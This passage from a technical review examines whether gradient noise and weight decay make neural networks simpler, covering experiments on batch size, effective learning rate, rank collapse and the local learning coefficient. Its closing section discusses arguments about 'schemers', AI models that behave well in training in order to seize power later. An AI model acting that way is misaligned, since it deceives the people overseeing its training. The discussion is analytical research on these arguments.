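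|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| After learning, no decay | 20 | 1 | 37 | 100 |
| After three decay times | 20 | 0.05 | 12 | 100 |

Most of the fall in effective rank happens without decay. The 90 directions keep their random starting values because nothing acts on them, and they are small only relative to the ten that grew. Decay is needed to remove them. After 3.9 decay times, each of the 90 values would be below a thousandth of the largest, which is negligible for most purposes.

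This division fits the evidence from real networks. Yunis found lower effective rank with true labels even without decay. Galanti and colleagues used a stricter count of rank, which batch size and learning rate noticeably affected only when decay was on. A fall in effective rank is therefore weak evidence that decay or noise has simplified a network. Many singular values close to zero are better evidence, at least for decay.

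Gradient noise under AdamW may even raise the rank. As calculated earlier, random updates alone can keep the standard deviation of each weight at about 0.012 near the end of training. If these random weights were independent, a 1,280-by-1,280 matrix would have full rank and singular values of up to about 0.86. Weight decay could then never shrink the unused directions to zero, because noise would keep adding to them. This is a rough estimate, since real gradient noise is far from independent between weights. Measuring the smallest singular values of language models that differ only in batch size and were trained for the same number of steps would test it.

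## What changes when batch size or weight decay is changed

Uneven singular values and silent neurons can have many causes, and measuring a finished model rarely shows which one is responsible. A better test is to train the same network twice, changing only the batch size or only the weight decay. When language models see each text about once, a smaller batch slows training but has little lasting effect on the loss or the outputs. Weight decay affects the loss mostly by keeping updates large relative to the weights, which can happen without making the network simpler. Both matter more when training repeats the same data. But most of these experiments compared losses and outputs, which can stay the same while rank and the number of distinct neurons change.

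### Batch size on fresh and repeated data

Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, trained three kinds of network at several batch sizes, on fresh data and on a smaller dataset that they repeated many times:

| Network | Fresh data | Repeated data |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-5m, 5 million synthetic images similar to CIFAR-10 | 50,000 of these images |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional | ImageNet, 10 passes with random alterations | 128,000 ImageNet images |
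| GPT-2 small, 124M parameters | C4, a large collection of web text | About 100 million tokens of C4 |

The ImageNet runs only imitate single-pass training, since they used each photograph ten times.

Vyas and colleagues compared the runs after equal numbers of gradient steps. This isolates the effect of noise on each step, but it gives larger batches more data. A 4,800-step run on C4 covers 0.6 billion tokens with a batch of 64 sequences and 5 billion with a batch of 512. When they instead compared ResNet-18 runs after equal numbers of images, the runs with larger batches did worse because they had taken fewer steps.

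Models trained with larger batches stayed ahead throughout on fresh data. On repeated data, they learned faster at first but levelled off at a higher test loss, and models trained with smaller batches overtook them. The GPT-2 runs used Adam without weight decay, so weight decay can't explain the difference between fresh and repeated text.

This pattern is consistent with noise simplifying networks. If noise helps by suppressing weak directions that fit chance patterns in the training set, it should help less when the network has little opportunity to fit such patterns. But the result only limits how much noise improves the loss. Noise could still remove neurons in single-pass training without improving the loss.

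### The "golden path" test

Smaller batches could do worse on fresh data because their noise leads training to a different and worse solution, or because it slows training along the route that noise-free gradient descent would take. Vyas and colleagues call that route the "golden path" and the second possibility the "golden path" hypothesis.

In one test, a GPT-2 run switched from batches of 64 to batches of 512 after 2,880 steps, which cut the variance of the gradient noise to an eighth. The loss dropped sharply, then followed nearly the same curve as in a run that had used batches of 512 from the start. The curve was shifted later because the noisy run had made less progress. ResNet-18 showed the same effect without the shift. Reducing the batch size instead made the loss jump and then follow the curve of a small-batch run.

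Two models can have equal losses and make different predictions, so Vyas and colleagues also compared outputs. For each test example, they took half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities. If one model assigns three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and another assigns 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the distance is 0.1. They trained a ResNet-18 for 1,500 steps with noisier batches of 32, then switched to batches of 512. Soon after the switch, its predictions were as close to those of a large-batch model with the same loss as the predictions of two large-batch models with different random starting weights were to each other. GPT-2 behaved the same way.

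They also prove that for a quadratic loss, noise doesn't change the path of the average weights and only raises the average loss. The proof assumes that the noise has constant strength, but near a mirror the noise shrinks as the weights get closer to it. The average weights would also poorly describe a typical run there. In the earlier example of repeatedly multiplying a number by 1.5 or 0.5, the average stays constant while nearly every run goes to zero.

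### What equal losses can hide

Vyas and colleagues limit their golden path hypothesis to losses and outputs. They write that the simple version fails for weights, partly because of permutation symmetries and dead neurons. Both features matter for collapse, so the hypothesis could hold even if small and large batches produce different numbers of working neurons.

For example, replacing a neuron that has an outgoing weight of 2 with two copies that each have an outgoing weight of 1 does not change the network's output for any input. The two networks would therefore have the same outputs and losses but different numbers of duplicate neurons.

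Two networks can also produce nearly equal outputs when one has lost directions that the other kept. In Chen and colleagues' linear model, losing a direction with signal s raises the loss by ½s². The increase is 0.125 for a strong direction with s = 0.5, but only 0.00045 for a weak one with s = 0.03. According to the theory, noise removes only weak directions, which barely affect the loss. The quick recovery after a switch to larger batches makes it unlikely that noise had destroyed anything important, but it is only slight evidence about whether weak directions were lost.

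Andriianov and colleagues used spectral weight decay to more than halve the effective rank of a language model, with little effect on its loss.

The ResNet-18 runs in the output comparison were also short. They lasted 12,000 steps, while Chen and colleagues found their large groups of duplicates after 100,000 to a million steps. Even if both batch sizes had produced equally few duplicates after 12,000 steps, the numbers might differ in longer runs.

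### Accurate classifiers without gradient noise

Full-batch training removes gradient noise altogether. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with all 50,000 images in every step. With settings designed for small batches, the result was poor, but three changes closed the gap:

| Training | Steps | Test accuracy |
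|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Longer, with a new learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Plus a limit on the length of the gradient | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Plus a gradient penalty and a higher learning rate | 3,000 | 95.68% |

These runs still altered the images at random, which adds some noise, so Geiping and colleagues also trained on ten fixed, altered copies of each image. Full-batch training then had no randomness after the starting weights were chosen. It reached 95.11% accuracy, compared with 95.20% for SGD.

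Gradient noise is therefore unnecessary for good accuracy on this task. That doesn't mean the pressure it creates is unnecessary, because they designed the penalty to reproduce it. The penalty divides the data into fixed blocks and adds

η/4 × the average squared length of the blocks' gradients

to the loss. Earlier theoretical work had derived this term as the average effect of small-batch noise.

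Applied to the product unit, this penalty has a familiar form. The gradient is g·w on u and g·u on w, so its squared length is g²(u² + w²). Once the unit fits the data, the average of g² over blocks of S examples is v/S, and the penalty is

(ηv/4S) × (u² + w²).

If v doesn't depend on the weights, this is an L2 penalty with λ = ηv/(2S). For blocks of one example, that is the strength Chen and colleagues conjectured for gradient noise. With η = 0.1, v = 1 and S = 128, λ is about 0.0004, close to the ordinary weight decay of 0.0005 in the SGD runs. The final full-batch network may therefore have had about as much pressure toward simplicity as the SGD network, but without the randomness. In a real classifier, v falls as the network fits its data, so the pressure would weaken.

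The run without the penalty, which reached 93.85%, is more useful for separating the effects of gradient noise and weight decay, because it had weight decay but neither gradient noise nor a substitute for it. This is one of the controls missing from Chen and colleagues' experiments. Geiping and colleagues trained VGG-16 in the same way, so one could count duplicate neurons in both types of network. The comparison would need to adjust for the amount of decay, because if the full-batch run kept the baseline's decay and momentum, it lasted about 4 decay times, while the SGD run lasted about 29.

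### Weight decay keeps gradient noise alive

The opposite control, noise without decay, is hard to set up because removing weight decay from a classifier can also remove most of its gradient noise. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) explain how this happens with cross-entropy loss in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* Once a classifier gets every training example right, training can keep lowering the loss by enlarging the weights, which makes the predictions more confident. As the loss approaches zero, so do the gradients of individual examples and the noise. Weight decay limits the growth of the weights, which keeps the loss, and therefore the noise, above zero.

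A two-class example shows how quickly gradient noise can shrink as the weights grow. If the network's score favours the correct class by m, the slope of the loss is 1/(1 + eᵐ), which is 0.12 at m = 2 and 0.000045 at m = 10. In a two-layer ReLU network without biases, making every weight 2.24 times larger raises m from 2 to 10. The variance of the gradient noise depends on the square of the slope, and that square falls by a factor of about 7 million.

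D'Angelo and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet at many learning rates (η) and weight decay values (λ). The training loss and the noise both rose with the product ηλ, and runs with similar products had similar test errors. The best product was about 0.005, which corresponds to a decay time, 1/(ηλ), of only 200 steps. The decay time for Chen and colleagues' VGG-16 was 2,000 steps, with momentum included.

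One conjecture is that the noise adds a penalty on the squared sensitivity of the network's output to its weights. For the product unit, this sensitivity is u² + w² when the input is 1, so the noise would again act like an L2 penalty. The measured sensitivity fell as ηλ, the product of learning rate and weight decay, rose, but it does not measure how many neurons or directions the networks used.

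Networks trained with the same weight decay coefficient λ ended with the same weight norm and training loss after the learning rate dropped, but those that started with a higher learning rate were more accurate, so the size of the weights did not explain the difference in test error. Weight decay improved accuracy only when combined with a high learning rate, which fits the explanation based on gradient noise.

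This also weakens the evidence from Galanti and colleagues' control runs that noise alone can't lower the rank. Batch size barely affected the rank in those runs without weight decay, but the classifiers may have had little noise left once they fitted the data. A better control would be to train without weight decay while adding fresh label errors throughout, so that the noise doesn't disappear.

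### The effective learning rate

In single-pass language modelling, the training loss does not approach zero and overfitting is rarely a problem. D'Angelo and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on web text and found almost no difference between training and validation loss, even without weight decay. Yet the final training loss was lower with weight decay λ = 0.1 or 0.3 than with none, so decay must have improved the optimisation itself.

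Their explanation is the effective learning rate, which compares the size of an update with the size of the weights it changes. For Adam-type optimizers it is

effective learning rate = η / ‖W‖,

where ‖W‖ is the norm of the weight matrix. Suppose a matrix has a norm of 20 and each update has a norm of 0.2. An update then changes the matrix by 1% of its size. If the norm grows to 60 while the updates stay the same, each one changes the matrix by only 0.33%. Growing weights therefore have the same effect as a falling learning rate, and weight decay prevents much of that growth.

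To test this, they trained the model without decay but adjusted the learning rate at each step to match the effective rate of a run with decay. The two loss curves matched throughout training. The gain from decay emerged only late in training, but it didn't require much decay in total. With λ = 0.1, the whole run lasted about 1.7 decay times, so a weight with no gradient to sustain it would still have kept 19% of its initial value.

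The match held only with 32-bit numbers. With bfloat16, the 16-bit format common in language model training, the run without decay diverged. Between 128 and 256, bfloat16 can represent only whole numbers, so adding 0.4 to 200 gives 200. In further runs with longer texts and a learning rate of 0.001, all three models without decay failed late in training in bfloat16, while 32-bit training stayed stable. Adding weight decay prevented the failures. Lowering the learning rate to 0.0006 also prevented them but slowed learning. Numerical stability is therefore another benefit of weight decay that doesn't depend on a simpler network.

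### Matching loss curves with and without decay

In *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested the idea much more precisely by training models with very different learning rates and weight norms but the same effective learning rate at every step. The average difference in loss was below 0.005 in all 26 comparisons, which covered models of 100 million to a billion parameters, three datasets and three optimizers.

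For a 124-million-parameter Llama model, they also measured how much the loss varies for other reasons:

| Comparison | Average difference in loss |
|---|---|
| Different learning rates and norms, same effective rate | 0.0018 to 0.0026 |
| λ = 0.1 against no decay, same effective rate | 0.0048 |
| Different starting weights | 0.011 |
| Different order of the data | 0.016 |

Without weight decay, the weights grew so much that the learning rate had to rise from 0.0018 to about 0.04 to keep the effective rate the same. Matching the effective rate also worked in reverse, by lowering the learning rate of a run with weight decay to follow a run without it.

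The effective learning rate also explains why the benefit of decay often appears late. A run with decay can have a higher loss than one without early in training, then end with a lower one as the learning rate falls. Its larger relative updates make faster progress but also add more noise, which hides the progress until the updates become small. Liu and colleagues used this to improve on decay by keeping the weight norm close to that of a run with λ = 0.3 for most of training, then letting it grow faster near the end. The final loss was lower than with λ = 0.3 even though the weights ended up larger, so small final weights were not the source of the benefit.

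The match depends on the architecture. Removing the normalisation of queries and keys raised the average difference from 0.0023 to 0.0052. Holding the adjustable scale factors in the other normalisation layers constant as well raised it to 0.018, as large as the difference caused by reordering the data. Rapid changes in the learning rate and norm also weakened the match, even when their ratio followed the same schedule.

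Within these limits, the effective learning rate accounts for most of weight decay's effect on pretraining loss. D'Angelo and colleagues cite a gain of about 0.02 from decay in earlier, larger models, while the difference remaining in the matched runs is 0.0048. Roughly, then, at most a quarter of the gain could come from anything else, including simplification.

### The same effective rate can give the same rank

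Matching the loss does not rule out simplification, because matching the effective learning rate can also reproduce the effect of decay on rank. Suppose the size of a matrix W doesn't affect the network's function, as with normalised queries. Each step with decay is

W′ = (1 − ηλ)W − ηU,

where U is the optimizer's update. Let a be the factor by which decay alone has shrunk the weights so far, so that a′ = (1 − ηλ)a. Dividing the equation by a′ gives

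V′ = V − (η/a′)U, where V = W/a.

This is training without decay at a learning rate of η/a′. If U depends only on the direction of the matrix, the matrices in the two runs stay exact multiples of each other. Their singular values are therefore in the same proportions, and their effective rank and pseudo-rank are the same.

For example, the matrix described earlier had ten strong singular values of 20 and 90 unused ones that shrank from 1 to 0.05 over three decay times. In the matching run without decay, the unused values would stay at 1 and the strong ones would grow to about 400. The learning rate in that run would have to rise about twentyfold, close to the 22-fold rise in Liu and colleagues' run. The effective rank is 12 with or without decay.

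A useful experiment would measure rank in three models: one with decay, one without decay at the usual learning rate, and one without decay at a learning rate matched to the first model's effective rate. If the first and third had equally low rank, decay would have lowered rank through the effective learning rate. If only the first had low rank, decay would have a separate effect on the weights that barely changes the loss.

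We should expect weight decay to have a separate effect mainly where the scale of the weights changes the network's output. Doubling both the value and output matrices makes an attention head's contribution four times larger, so the derivation above doesn't apply to them. Decay still penalises the nuclear norm of their product, yet it had the least effect on this product in Han and colleagues' models.

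Liu and colleagues limit their claim to the loss, since models with the same loss may differ in their weights, internal representations or performance on other tasks. This limit matters for fine-tuning. Han and colleagues found that more weight decay can improve a model after fine-tuning even when it raises the pretraining loss, so a theory of pretraining loss can't fully explain that benefit.

### Removing weight decay when text repeats

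The effect of removing weight decay depends strongly on whether the data repeat. In *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained billion-parameter models with and without decay, either on 96 billion different tokens or on 1 billion tokens repeated 96 times. They trained both autoregressive models, which predict the next token, and diffusion models, which learn to fill in tokens hidden at random.

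| Model | Removing decay, 96B different tokens | Removing decay, 1B tokens × 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | Faster learning | Much worse validation loss and benchmark scores |
| Diffusion | Faster learning | Little effect, though slightly worse at the end |

Both settings use the same number of tokens, so with the same batch size, learning rate and λ, training lasts the same number of decay times. The large difference in the autoregressive models therefore comes from repetition, not from the amount of decay.

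The single-pass result seems to contradict the gains that D'Angelo's and Liu's groups found at smaller scale. The learning rate may explain part of the difference. At λ = 0.1, Ni and colleagues' standard rate for models of this size, 0.0002, gives a decay time of 50,000 steps, while Liu and colleagues' peak rate of 0.0018 gives about 5,600. Slower decay would have a weaker effect on the size of the weights, so there would be less to gain from it. The learning-rate schedule could matter too, since the benefit of weight decay often appears only when the learning rate falls.

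Weight decay matters more when training data is repeated, because the model can then lower its training loss by memorising. Decay can counter this because, as with rarely active neurons, a unit is easier to remove when it helps on fewer examples. Suppose training repeats 1,000 texts. The L2 penalty needed to remove a unit that lowers the loss on only one text is a thousandth of that needed to remove a unit that lowers the loss by the same amount on every text. A moderate penalty can therefore remove the memorising unit and keep the general one. Under AdamW the threshold for removal would be less sharp, but the general unit should still be harder to remove.

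A model trained for a single pass over its data has few units that memorise specific texts, so weight decay has little to remove. This would explain why *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* found that the best weight decay (λ) rises with the number of passes. The same explanation fits the results for diffusion language models, which hide different tokens on each pass, making repeated text harder to memorise.

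Image classifiers show a similar but less extreme pattern. D'Angelo and colleagues trained ResNet-18 for a fixed number of steps on between 10,000 and 5 million images of CIFAR-5m. Weight decay lowered the test error when images were repeated many times, and lowered it slightly when each image was seen only once. On the small datasets, networks trained with weight decay still fitted every training image.

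Overconfidence is a simpler explanation for part of the damage in Ni and colleagues' autoregressive models. Without weight decay, a model that has memorised its training text can become too confident, which raises its validation loss even if its ranking of possible next tokens stays the same. But benchmark accuracy also fell, and overconfidence alone would have much less effect on that, so the model without decay had probably learned less that applied to new text.

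It is unknown whether the model with decay was also simpler. Ni and colleagues found that the norm of its weights was lower, but that can happen just because every weight shrank. The question may become more important if a shortage of new text becomes the main limit on training, as they expect. If developers respond by repeating data, large language models will train more often under the conditions in which weight decay has the most to remove.

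## What this means for claims that training favours simple solutions

Symmetry is one proposed reason why training might strongly favour simple solutions. It offers little support for that claim in large language models, because gradient noise and weight decay appear to remove only a small part of these models at the usual settings. But networks may also favour simple functions for reasons unrelated to this collapse, so weak collapse doesn't prove that the preference for simplicity is weak.

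### From symmetry to simple goals

The full argument has four steps:

1. Gradient noise and weight decay pull training toward symmetric subnetworks, in which neurons have vanished or become copies, or matrices have lost directions.
2. The pull is strong in networks of practical size.
3. A network with fewer independent parameters computes a simpler function.
4. Training therefore favours simple functions, and perhaps AI systems with simple goals.

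Chen and colleagues argue for the first step in general and for the second in small image classifiers. They connect fewer independent parameters to better accuracy on new data, but they prove this connection only for a linear network. Ziyin proves the first step for every mirror symmetry, given enough weight decay. He calls the resulting constraints "both good and bad" because they limit what a network can express but can also make it ignore noisy features.

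Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems* (since retitled *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory*), go furthest. They suggest that symmetry may work like Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest adequate explanation. They propose a "complexity hypothesis", that training settles at a level of symmetry whose complexity matches that of the task, and list objections to it themselves. Most of their examples need noise or weight decay as well as symmetry, and some of the same phenomena can occur without symmetry.

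None of these three papers discusses the goals of AI systems. That part of the argument comes from writing on AI safety.

### The evidence for a strong pull

Theorems and small experiments support the claim that training pulls networks toward simple solutions, but whether the pull comes from gradient noise or weight decay varies. In a comparison missing from the CIFAR experiments on duplicate neurons, Ziyin trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without weight decay and measured how closely the activity of neurons near the output was correlated. Blocks of neurons that responded alike formed with decay but were rare without it. Both networks were trained with SGD, so decay seems to have mattered more than noise. The test is indirect, since two neurons can respond alike to photographs from ten classes without having the same weights.

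For larger networks, Ziyin and colleagues compare two Vision Transformers pretrained on ImageNet, with about 80 million and 300 million parameters. The attention layers of the two models had similar degrees of symmetry, and the researchers take this as a sign that symmetry limits complexity whatever the size of the network. But they don't show matching models trained without weight decay, so the similarity could also mean that both models lost little complexity.

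They also conjecture that a layer can hold only a limited number of distinct neurons, however wide it is, because weight decay keeps every neuron's weights within a certain distance of zero and neurons that come close enough to each other merge. Their simplest count puts the limit at about λ⁻ⁿ neurons, where n is the number of weights per neuron. With λ = 0.1 and n = 2,048, that is 10²⁰⁴⁸, far more than any layer could contain. They describe a tighter limit that avoids this exponential growth and prove a special case of it. It is unknown whether the tighter limit would restrict a language model's layers.

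Symmetry can also keep a network simple without pushing it toward simpler solutions. Ziyin and colleagues trained a small network from tiny starting weights, so its neurons were nearly identical at first. The loss stayed flat for long periods and fell quickly whenever neurons became distinct. Such a network starts simple and grows more complex only as fitting the data requires. This matters less for networks that start with larger random weights, because their neurons are already distinct.

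### A billion-parameter example

The clearest effect in Han and colleagues' experiments was that the query-key rank of OLMo-2-1B fell by about half, which gives a way to estimate how much collapse could simplify a large model. In a model of roughly that shape, with 16 layers and a width of 2,048, each layer has a query matrix and a key matrix, each with 2,048 × 2,048 entries, or 4.2 million. Over 16 layers, these matrices contain 134 million parameters. Halving the rank of every query-key product would make half of them, or 67 million, unnecessary.

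The share this represents depends on the rest of the model. Assume 8,192 gated neurons per layer and separate input and output embeddings for 100,000 tokens:

| Part of the model | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Query and key matrices | 134 million |
| Value and output matrices | 134 million |
| Feed-forward layers | 805 million |
| Embeddings | 410 million |
| Total | 1.48 billion |

The saving is 4.5% of the total. If the input and output shared one set of embeddings, the total would be 1.28 billion and the saving would be 5.2%. For comparison, storing every weight in 15 bits instead of 16 would save 6% of the memory.

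Even 4.5% overestimates what training removed, because Han and colleagues measured pseudo-rank rather than exact rank. If a head's pseudo-rank falls from 120/128 to 60/128, the other 68 directions are weak but may still affect its output. The fall also required ten times the usual weight decay.

Vanished neurons would make even less difference. Each gated neuron in this model has 6,144 weights, so losing 1% of the neurons would remove 8 million parameters, or about 0.5% of the total. Duplicates could add to this, but by an unknown amount.

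These percentages don't measure how much of the model's behaviour would change, because a small group of parameters can affect behaviour far more than a large one.

### Low rank does not mean a simple function

A network can compute a complicated function with low-rank matrices. Suppose a network has 1,000 inputs, one layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons and a single output, and every neuron has the same incoming weights but a different bias. Both weight matrices have rank one, the first because its rows are identical and the second because there is only one output. The different biases mean that no two neurons are duplicates and each switches on at a different value of the weighted sum of the inputs. The output can therefore change slope at 1,000 arbitrary values of that sum, so it could trace several years of daily share prices.

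A full-rank matrix, however, can compute something very simple. The 1,000-by-1,000 identity matrix has the highest possible rank for its size, but it just returns its input.

True collapse is more informative about simplicity than low rank is. Ziyin and colleagues cite a theorem that a network in an exactly symmetric state trains like a smaller network. Its function can therefore be described with no more parameters than the smaller network has. This is only an upper limit, since the function may be far simpler. For instance, if all the weights going into the output are zero, a network with a million other weights still computes a constant.

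The third step of the argument is therefore true of the most complicated function a network could compute. It doesn't establish how complicated the network's actual function is, and it gives no reason to expect networks that haven't collapsed to compute complicated functions.

### Simple functions are more common among random networks

When a network's weights are chosen at random, simple functions tend to come up much more often than complicated ones. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) proposed that this bias explains why networks with far more parameters than training examples can still do well on new data.

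The constant function illustrates why such a bias is plausible. One large negative bias term at the output can make a classifier output "no" for every input, whatever its other weights are, whereas a particular irregular pattern of outputs requires many weights to have suitable values at once.

In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) measured the bias towards simple functions in a setting small enough to analyse in detail. Their networks took seven yes-or-no inputs and gave a yes-or-no answer, so there were 128 possible input combinations and 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions. They sampled 100 million random networks and measured each function's complexity, K, by how well its list of 128 answers compresses.

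The probability of a function fell roughly in proportion to 2⁻ᴷ, while the number of functions with a given K grows roughly in proportion to 2ᴷ. There are about a thousand times as many functions with K = 20 as with K = 10, but each is about a thousand times less likely, so the two groups come up about equally often. Without this bias, nearly every randomly chosen function would be very complicated.

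Mingard and colleagues then tested whether the bias affects what a network learns. With the tanh activation, starting from more widely spread random weights weakens the bias. They trained networks with standard deviations of 1 and 8 until they got all 64 training inputs right, then tested them on the other 64:

| Learner | Simple target | Very complicated target |
|---|---|---|
| Network with the stronger bias | Good | Poor |
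| Network with the weaker bias | Much worse | Poor |
| Random choice among all functions that fit | No better than chance | No better than chance |

Even in the network with the weaker bias, random weights produced the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as often as the average function. But complicated functions were so numerous that this bias was still too weak for the network to do well on simple targets.

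Mingard and colleagues predicted which functions SGD would find by multiplying how often random weights produce functions of a given complexity by how likely such functions are to fit the training data. For example, a function that is wrong on 10% of inputs has about a 0.1% chance of fitting 64 random examples. The predictions closely matched the trained networks for several targets and training-set sizes. To a first approximation, SGD therefore found the same kinds of functions as drawing random weights until one set fits the data.

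This preference for simplicity doesn't depend on collapse. They recorded each function as soon as the training error reached zero, so there was no long period afterwards in which noise or decay could remove neurons. A network can also compute a simpler function without losing any neurons. If a task needs one neuron and the network has two, the second can have outgoing weights of zero and incoming weights of any size. A function that needs both neurons constrains all these weights, so it takes up a smaller part of the space of possible settings. The unused neuron adds nothing to the function, but Chen and colleagues would still count it as independent if its incoming weights were large.

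The main objection is that the direct evidence comes from small networks. Mingard and colleagues found similar patterns in fully connected networks trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, but these networks are too large for researchers to calculate the same predictions. Language models are harder still, because random weights almost never produce fluent text, so researchers can't find a model's useful functions by sampling weights at random.

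Changing the spread of the starting weights may affect how well SGD works as well as which functions are common. The accurate predictions for the small networks make this explanation less likely there, but don't rule it out for images. Mingard and colleagues limit their claim to why large networks generalise at all. They expect much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 to come from other biases, and don't exclude a further contribution from SGD.

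The theory also has a gap. Valle-Pérez and colleagues list conditions under which a map from parameters to functions should favour simple outputs. One condition is, roughly, that the map shouldn't produce mostly random-looking outputs, and they describe it as "perhaps the least understood".

### Degeneracy and the local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed, starts from a trained solution instead of random weights. Its central idea is degeneracy, meaning that the weights can change in some directions with little or no effect on the loss. A solution with more such directions is simpler in the sense that its weights need less precision.

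Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, turn this into a number, the local learning coefficient (LLC). Take all the weight settings near a solution whose loss is within ε of the minimum, and measure their volume. As ε shrinks, so does the volume, usually in proportion to ε raised to some power. That power is the LLC. For two weights a and b, it works as follows:

| Loss near the solution | LLC | Volume left when ε halves |
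|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | 1 | 50% |
| a², with no effect from b | 1/2 | 71% |
| a²b⁴ | 1/4 | 84% |

If the loss rises quadratically in every direction, the local learning coefficient (LLC) is half the number of parameters, and degeneracy makes it smaller. In the product unit with a target of 4, the LLC is 1/2 both at u = 4, w = 1 and at u = w = 2, so balancing the weights alone doesn't change it.

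*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) gives an example where the LLC matches a simple parameter count. Its toy model represents features as the corners of a polygon. Moving from five corners to six fixes three more parameters, which raises the LLC from 7 to 8.5 and lowers the loss from 0.069 to 0.048, so the solution with the lower loss is also the more complex one.

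Bayesian statistics, which weighs every setting of the parameters by how well it explains the data, makes this trade-off explicit. With n examples, the region around a solution has a cost of approximately

n × loss + LLC × ln n,

and the region with the lowest cost gets the most weight. Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.50 and an LLC of 10, and another has a loss of 0.49 and an LLC of 30. The simpler solution wins up to about 20,000 examples, and the more accurate one wins after that. The theory therefore predicts a preference for simplicity that weakens as the data provide more evidence for a complex solution.

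Researchers estimate the LLC by making small random changes to trained weights, with a pull back toward their original values, and measuring the average rise in loss. Lau and colleagues found this method accurate on linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, for which the true values are known. In ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all lowered the estimated LLC and raised test accuracy. In the earlier CIFAR experiments, however, smaller batches had no consistent effect on the number of independent neurons. If both results are reliable, gradient noise may make a network more degenerate without merging its neurons. The true LLC of a ResNet is unknown, so these estimates are useful only for comparing similar networks.

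In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) extended the measurements to Pythia, a family of open language models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded each model's weights to a limited set of values and found the smallest set that kept the increase in loss within 0.5. Models with a higher LLC needed more values. For the checkpoints they included in their linear fits, the LLC accounted for 98% of the variation.

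This supports the view that the LLC measures something real in large models, with some reservations. An increase of 0.5 in the loss is large, since it raises perplexity by 65%. The estimates are also sensitive to the method's settings. The theory predicts a linear relationship with the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of values, but the paper reports a linear relationship with bits in one place and with the number of values in another.

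The local learning coefficient (LLC) rose as training went on in every Pythia model plotted. The models became more complex and harder to compress, so training added more complexity than gradient noise and weight decay may have removed. Training could still favour simple solutions, because a model can become steadily more complex and still reach each level of loss in the simplest way. Showing this preference would require comparing different solutions with the same loss.

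A deeper objection is that the LLC measures simplicity relative to the architecture. For example, a model with one weight w could compute (1 − w²) × T(x), where T is a fixed table of random numbers. At w = 0 the model returns the table, and at w = 1 it always returns zero. If the table is the correct answer, the loss near w = 0 is proportional to w⁴ and the LLC is 1/4. If zero is the correct answer, the loss near w = 1 is proportional to (w − 1)² and the LLC is 1/2. The random table therefore has the lower LLC and counts as simpler than the zero function. Real architectures aren't built this way, but the example shows that a low LLC doesn't guarantee that a person would find the function simple.

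The formula also describes Bayesian learning with a lot of data. SGD does not necessarily select solutions in the same way, even if it often does in small networks.

### Simplicity in arguments about AI goals

Some arguments about AI safety assume that training favours simple solutions. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines whether training could produce a schemer, a model that performs well in training because it has worked out that this will help it gain power later. A schemer could have almost any final goal that gives it a reason to seek power, including a very simple one. A model that sincerely wants what its developers intended needs one specific goal, which may be complicated. If training favours simple goals, this is a reason to expect schemers.

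Carlsmith thinks the advantage from simpler goals is small. It is also hard to say which goals are simpler. He doubts, for example, that "five minutes" is meaningfully simpler than "a month", though a model that cares about the next month might seem more likely to develop longer-term goals than one that cares about the next five minutes.

A simple goal may also require complicated computation. Much of a helpful assistant's good behaviour could come from learned habits and rules of thumb. A schemer, which behaves well in training in order to gain power later, has to base its good behaviour on a calculation about future power and be ready to abandon that behaviour. Carlsmith gives the example of AlphaStar, a system that pursues victory flexibly in the computer game StarCraft. It would have to be much more goal-directed to play well as part of a plan to gain power after training. Comparisons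 of simplicity should therefore cover whole networks, including all the reasoning that each goal requires.

Measurements of rank are far too coarse for this comparison. Suppose a simpler goal saves 1,000 parameters in the billion-parameter model above. That is less than a ten-thousandth of a percent of the total, while halving the query-key rank affects 67 million parameters, which could serve almost any function. Two models with different goals could have the same rank in every matrix.

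How much a small difference in complexity matters also depends on the source of the preference for simplicity. If a function's probability falls in proportion to 2⁻ᴷ, where K is its complexity in bits, a function that is 20 bits simpler is about a million times as likely. Even a small difference in complexity between goals would then matter, provided that the rule holds for functions as complicated as a language model. The effect of weight decay depends instead on the size of the weights and how strongly the data support them, so a complicated goal could survive it if its weights are small or well supported.

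Weak weight decay can still determine which of two solutions a network learns when both fit the training data equally well. It did so in modular addition, but over far more decay times than GPT-3's pretraining lasted. Decay favoured the solution with smaller weights in that case, and nobody has shown that a schemer would need smaller weights than an honest model.

Carlsmith gives more weight to a counting argument: many more possible goals would lead to scheming than to sincere cooperation, so a model that performs well in training is likely to be a schemer. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject this reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They point out that a similar count would predict that neural networks always fail on new data, because nearly all the functions that fit a training set give wrong answers elsewhere. In Mingard and colleagues' experiment,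 for example, about 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the 64 training inputs. Choosing among them at random gives chance accuracy on the other inputs, but trained networks do much better on simple targets.

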